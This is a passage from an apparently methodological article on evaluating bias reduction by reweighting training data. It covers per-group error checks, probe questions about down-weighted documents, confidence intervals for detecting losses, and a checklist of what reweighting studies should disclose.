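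Overall accuracy can also hide damage to particular groups. Across Ginjala and colleagues' six seeds, the error rate varied by only 0.04 points on recordings like the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different dataset. The seed with the lowest error on the familiar recordings had the highest error on Common Voice. Different seeds caused these changes, but unequal weights could do similar harm without affecting the usual validation score. The evaluation should therefore measure accuracy separately for each group and dialect, with enough examples of each.

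The most specific test uses questions about the subjects of the down-weighted documents. For a language model, these can be written from the documents themselves, such as where Kaj Aage Strand worked, and mixed with questions about other documents on astronomy. If scores fall only on the first kind, the model has lost individual facts, but if they fall on both, it has lost coverage of astronomy. Questions from documents that kept a weight of 1 show how much scores vary even when a document's weight is unchanged. Neither McGovern nor Brunet and colleagues ran such a test.

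A serious loss can go undetected on a small question set. At 60% accuracy, a score based on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A model can therefore be damaged without showing a statistically significant drop, so it is better to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. If a loss of up to one point is acceptable and the interval runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.9, the model hasn't passed.

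### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes results from reweighted data should include:

- the bias metric, its complete word lists or questions, and which of them helped set the weights
- the unit of weighting, such as a document, sentence or token, and whether the weight applied to counts, losses or sampling
- the distribution of the weights, including the smallest, the largest and the share equal to 0 or 1
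- the effective sample size, for the whole corpus and for each affected group or subject
- the number of seeds per arm, the reason for that number, any pairing, and the mean and standard deviation of every score
- the results of all the comparison arms, on the damage tests as well as the bias metric
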